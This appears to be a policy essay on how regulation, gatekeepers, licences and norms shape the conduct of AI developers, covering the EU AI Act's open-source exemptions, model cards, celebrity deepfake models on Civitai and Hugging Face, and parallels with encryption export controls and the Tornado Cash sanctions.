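The rules that changed conduct most clearly had either a gatekeeper or a regulator that used its powers. The main exception is the DNA moratorium, which was short. Visibility was not enough by itself. Anyone could look up a trial with overdue results, but for years nobody did much about it. Agreement was not enough either, since chemical companies endorsed Responsible Care and many did little to cut pollution. It was also not always necessary, since French websites added refusal buttons that reduced their advertising income. Six cases are too few to rank these conditions, and researchers probably study famous successes and failures more than ordinary rules.

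Large AI companies meet the first condition only for the documents they publish. A missing safety framework is a clearer violation than a missing bias audit under New York City's hiring-algorithm law, but outsiders can't see whether a company ran the tests it promised. In their testing, developers resemble the chemical companies that assessed their own progress, but chemical plants at least had to report their emissions publicly.

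Developers similarly agree on some norms but not others. The leading companies accept that they should publish frameworks, and more than a thousand of their employees have supported preparing for a slowdown. But the companies have weakened their promises to pause, so there is no settled norm about what a developer should give up when a test goes badly.

No gatekeeper regularly turns away AI developers that neglect safety. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could perhaps do so, but none has a role like a medical journal's or the FDA's. The federal government came closest in June 2026, when its export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

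Regulators have stronger enforcement powers in Europe than in California, but the AI Office has not yet fined anyone, just as the regulators of online tracking had not in 2018. If it waits two and a half years to do so, developers may come to treat their own habits as the standard, as websites did. California's main threat so far is its undecided lawsuit against OpenAI.

In an AI version of INPO, developers would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their work, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. American nuclear utilities largely avoided this problem because they mostly served separate regions, used very similar technology and had few secrets to protect from one another. Independent inspectors could reduce the problem for AI developers. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that these inspectors should examine the tests themselves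 and report failures to a regulator that can act on them. If they check only whether a company has a risk committee and a written procedure, developers could pass every audit without making their models any safer.

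## Open-source developers and the sites that host their models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can stop offering it but cannot recall the copies. Inspectors can visit a laboratory that keeps its model on its own computers, but they have no single place to inspect once thousands of strangers have copied a model.

Companies that release open-weight models, such as Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI, have offices, lawyers and revenue within a regulator's reach. Independent developers train the released models further, often alone, unpaid and under a pseudonym. Hosting sites store the results and help people find them. Hugging Face, the largest, had more than three million public models in September 2026, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

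### Why the same threat has different effects

Suppose a volunteer who uses their real name, an anonymous uploader and a company are each deciding whether to release a modified model that might break a law. All the figures are invented.

| | Named volunteer | Anonymous uploader | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to them | $300 | $300 | $5 million |
| Chance of legal action | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
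| Cost of legal action | $50,000 | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Expected cost | $500 | $0.50 | $20,000 |
| Decision | Don't release | Release | Release |

The volunteer gives up even though legal action is very unlikely, because a hobby is worth little money and a lawsuit could be ruinous. A volunteer who dislikes risk would give up at an even smaller chance of legal action. The anonymous uploader carries on, and would stop only if the legal cost reached $30 million, far more than such a person could pay. The threat therefore stops only the person who was willing to be accountable. A regulator could correct this by identifying more anonymous uploaders, but that is slow when they live in many countries. Putting pressure on the site that hosts their models is usually easier.

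### What the EU exempts and what still applies

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, make no money from the model, and let anyone use, change and share it.

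Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". Developers of every general-purpose model must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemptions do not apply to the most powerful models, generally those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

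Most independent modifiers have no duties under these rules. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies such a model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the 10^23 threshold, a home graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second would need more than ten years to reach that limit.

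A small developer that does have duties could be fined up to €15 million. That limit is for companies with low turnover, but it would also cover a research group with none. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine would probably be far smaller, but a nervous volunteer may notice only the maximum. The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a developer abroad, especially since the exemption means there may be no European representative to contact.

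### What open developers know about the law

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the AI Act in everything public up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to issue fines. Of more than 4.2 million documents describing models, datasets and applications, 1,394 mentioned the Act. Among the two million that described models, about one in 2,000 did.

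In 94 percent of the model documents that mentioned the Act, the owner did no more than claim to comply, classify the model under the Act or state who was responsible for compliance, often the user. One owner argued that a model fell outside the Act because it had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act itself.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap between what developers publish and what they document about compliance, and want hosting sites to check for this gap automatically. But their count does not show how many developers are breaking the law, because most of the models are probably too small, or too lightly modified, for their developers to have any duties under the Act. A developer can also comply without naming the Act. A better test would check whether the developer of each open model trained with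 more than 10^23 operations has published a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

The search found one company that changed its conduct. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, withdrew them and said it wanted to "get ahead of" the Act's requirements. It also said it was tidying up its range of models, so it may have given up little by withdrawing them. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

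Users did little to enforce the Act against one another. Only 15 discussions on the site alleged a violation, and one person started ten of them. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases, and owners hid two of the discussions. Acemoglu and Jackson's model would predict little reporting in a community that does not share a law's aims, but many users may not have known about the Act.

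Publicly funded teams know much more about the law, and some do more than it may require. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports eight interviews about European projects. For scientific research, EU copyright law lets research organisations analyse works they have lawful access to, even if the owner objects. Everyone else must leave out works whose owners have opted out. PLLUM, a Polish project run entirely by research institutions, could have used the research rule but chose the stricter one because businesses would also use its model. SOOFI, a German project, started with the research rule and later switched to the stricter one.

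Another project, which collects publications about climate change, respects opt-outs although it believes it does not have to. One of its staff said they did not want someone to decide the exception did not cover them and "force us to reevaluate everything". Nobody had threatened these projects with a particular fine, but they wanted to avoid having to start again. That is a form of deterrence, although the climate project also wanted to protect its reputation. Eight interviews are too few to show how common such caution is, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski want lawmakers to widen the exceptions. Still, the interviews are good evidence that uncertainty about a law can restrain careful developers without any enforcement.

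### Model cards

Open-source developers were publishing model cards before the AI Act existed. A model card, usually a page or two long, describes what a model is for, how its developer trained it and where it may fail. Model cards became common without any law requiring them, so they are a useful test of what a norm can achieve alone.

The best-known study is now out of date. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards before the Act's duties applied. According to a summary by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card at the time, and developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. By September 2026, 66 percent of models had a card.

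That increase may reflect a spreading norm, but there are other possible explanations. The newer count includes any card file, even one with no meaningful content. Some popular training tools create a card automatically, so a developer may publish one without deciding to. The AI Act is unlikely to explain much of the increase, since so few cards mention it and open-source developers are exempt from most of its documentation duties.

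Developers also still leave out what matters most for safety. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. They usually found technical details but little about safety or how the model reaches its answers. Kapitsaki studied 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found that under 7 percent had a section on bias and limitations. Developers gain much more from explaining how to run a model, because more people can then use it, than from listing its faults.

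Developers seem more likely to document their work when it has an audience. Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86 percent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9 percent of those that nobody had downloaded. Owners of popular datasets may feel that others expect documentation, or good documentation may have made those datasets popular. In either case, the norm of documenting datasets is weakest among obscure projects, which regulators are also least likely to notice.

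Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* reassures developers that many of the practices the Act calls for are already common in open source. Developers do commonly publish model cards, but they fill them in much less often, so a law that required detailed information about limitations would require more change from developers than one that only required a document.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

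Some developers use licences to try to turn a norm into a legal duty. A behavioural-use licence, like Stable Diffusion's, lets anyone download and change a model but forbids certain uses, such as harassing people. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

Licences that restrict how a model may be used are hard to enforce. The developer would have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and pay for a lawsuit that might recover nothing. The victim of a harassing image usually has no rights under the licence. Many people who modify models do not state which licence applies. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 38 percent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in a form that software could read.

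The licence on Stable Diffusion did not keep abusive versions off the main hosting sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 127 modified versions that targeted real people and also signalled sexual content, mostly by naming people who work in adult films. A licence may still deter companies, which have lawyers who read it and money to lose, but it probably has little effect on people who modify models anonymously.

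EU law may also discourage such licences. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a licence counts as free and open-source only if it grants the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues take this to mean that people must be able to use the model without restrictions. On that reading, a developer that forbids harmful uses could lose the exemption and have to produce more paperwork than one that permits everything.

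### Models that imitate real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how easily people could download a model for making fake images of a particular person. By the end of 2024, Civitai, a hosting site popular with people who make AI images, offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 models for imitating real people that the researchers studied more closely, 96 percent targeted women. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

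These models are easy to make, and most are small add-ons to an existing image generator. According to online guides, 20 pictures of a person, a home computer with a powerful graphics card and about 15 minutes are enough. The study did not measure how many sexual images people produced with the models. Only 14.5 percent of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 percent "nude", but owners had reason to hide a sexual purpose because the site prohibited it.

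The people who make these models earn little from them, so a penalty that took away their profits would achieve nothing. They were evidently not doing it for the tips, which totaled about $1,500 for all the Celebrity models, or roughly four cents per model. A few of them were very active, however, and one had uploaded 975 models. Banning such users could remove many models at once, though the users could return under other names.

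Each site's rules seem to have mattered. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but not the models that could make them, so the owner of such a model could advertise it with non-sexual pictures.

| Popular modified versions | Share imitating real people on Hugging Face | Share imitating real people on Civitai |
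|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.3% | 11% |
| Flux, a newer image generator | 14.5% | 35% |

Civitai also attracted more people who wanted such images, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Hugging Face did not enforce its rule consistently, since almost 200 of these models were still available there. But a site can block uploads when it acts firmly. Civitai strictly prohibited realistic depictions of children and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site for making realistic images of minors.

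Payment companies then forced Civitai to go further. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it because of the sexual AI content on the site. Civitai soon banned all models and images of real people, saying its new payment partners required this. The United States had just passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent. The act also requires sites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

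Civitai had already declared that everyone has a right to their own likeness, but it kept hosting the models until it lost its card payments. This is strong evidence for deterrence, although the threat came from a business partner. The payment companies may have feared legal trouble or bad publicity, so the new laws may also have influenced Civitai indirectly. Like medical journals that reject unregistered trials, payment companies can act without proving a violation in court. They can therefore also cut off a site whose content is legal, and its owners may have little chance to appeal.

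The ban moved some of the models instead of eliminating them. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited them. That is about a seventh of the number Civitai had hosted at the end of 2024. Others remained on people's own computers. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, which matters when the user is a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate. It would hardly have inconvenienced a determined user.

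The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security reports. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so an app's maker cannot avoid the ban by publishing the code. It is less clear how the ban applies to a small add-on that works only when combined with an image generator. Regulators will find it easier to act against a website that produces the images itself, as they did with Grok, than against someone who shares a file. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

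### Encryption in the 1990s

Few people in open source defend models built to make abusive images. Developers resist a law much more when it restricts something they believe they have a right to publish.

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. His supporters published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. People abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Some protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code.

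Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that such code was a form of speech. The government relaxed its encryption rules substantially in 2000. By then, programmers were breaking or mocking the rules to show what they stood for. The rules had changed what publishing code meant to them, but in the opposite direction from what the government wanted.

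Nobody measured programmers' attitudes before and after the rules, and many already distrusted the government, so their resistance may have come more from that distrust than from the rules. Unlike the independent programmers, large companies often complied by selling weaker encryption abroad, because they could not risk breaking export law.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is open-source software that hides who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, so an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. The software runs on public blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls, and nobody can delete it. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

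GitHub removed the project's code and its main developers' accounts. The digital-rights group EFF, which had backed Bernstein in the 1990s, then represented Matthew Green, a computer scientist who wanted to keep the code public for teaching and research. EFF reports that a court later said the sanctions did not bar developers from studying or teaching the code, so GitHub had probably removed more than the law required. A host has reason to be overcautious because it gains little from any one project and could lose a lot by defending it.

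Users reacted just as quickly. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that activity fell by more than 90 percent within a month on all three blockchains they studied. It did not recover after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Deterrence explains the fall, but it explains the failure to recover only if users still feared prosecution. Another reason activity stayed low is that the software hides each user among the others, so each person who leaves makes it less useful to those who remain. Similarly, developers in a threshold model may drop a practice because others have.

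The people who left Tornado Cash were probably the more law-abiding ones. In *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, Wu and Bear (2026) found that the share of depositors whose money came from mainstream exchanges, which usually check customers' identities, fell from about 14 percent to under 3 percent. They cite another study in which attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of security incidents on Ethereum, the largest of the three blockchains. Many users moved to Railgun, a rival that began screening deposits for stolen money in 2023. Railgun's share of activity among privacy tools rose from 13 percent in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025. The sanctions may therefore have helped make screening a normal feature, at least among users who wanted to stay within the law.

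The companies that process transactions responded more slowly. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) studied "builders", which assemble Ethereum transactions into batches. The share of batches containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. Some large builders began to exclude these transactions only after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, which suggests they had doubted whether the law applied. After the ruling, two builders produced more than half of the batches that still included Tornado Cash transactions. These batches paid lower fees on average, so Brownworth and colleagues concluded that the holdouts were acting on principle, not for money. The holdouts seem to have followed a norm against censorship despite the sanctions.

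The effect on developers is much harder to measure. They had good reason to be afraid, because governments prosecuted individuals as well as sanctioning the software. A Dutch court sentenced one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison, according to DL News. In 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of a money-transmitting offence but could not agree on more serious charges. His retrial on those charges is due in April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

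The available figures on developers are only suggestive. DL News reports that the American share of open-source crypto developers fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 18 percent in 2025. But an investor quoted by Fortune (2024) blamed much of an earlier decline on uncertainty about securities regulation. Crypto was also growing in other countries, so the American share could have fallen without fewer Americans writing code. To isolate the effect of the prosecutions, researchers would need to compare developers of privacy software with similar developers whose work carried no risk of prosecution.

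GitHub's sanctions restrictions provide better evidence. In 2019 GitHub limited its services in several places under American sanctions, including Iran, and it lifted some of the limits in 2021. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) examined about 156,000 user profiles and found that many of the affected developers worked around the limits and returned to GitHub once it lifted them. This does not show that prosecutions have no effect on developers, because losing access to a service is a milder penalty than being jailed, as Pertsev was.

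An AI model would be harder to suppress than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash can hide a payment only if other people keep using the same pool, but a downloaded model works no matter how many others use it. Sanctions on a dangerous open-weight model might lead hosts to remove it and careful developers to stop improving it. They would do little about the copies already on people's computers, so the law is most likely to prevent harm if it applies before the developer releases the model.
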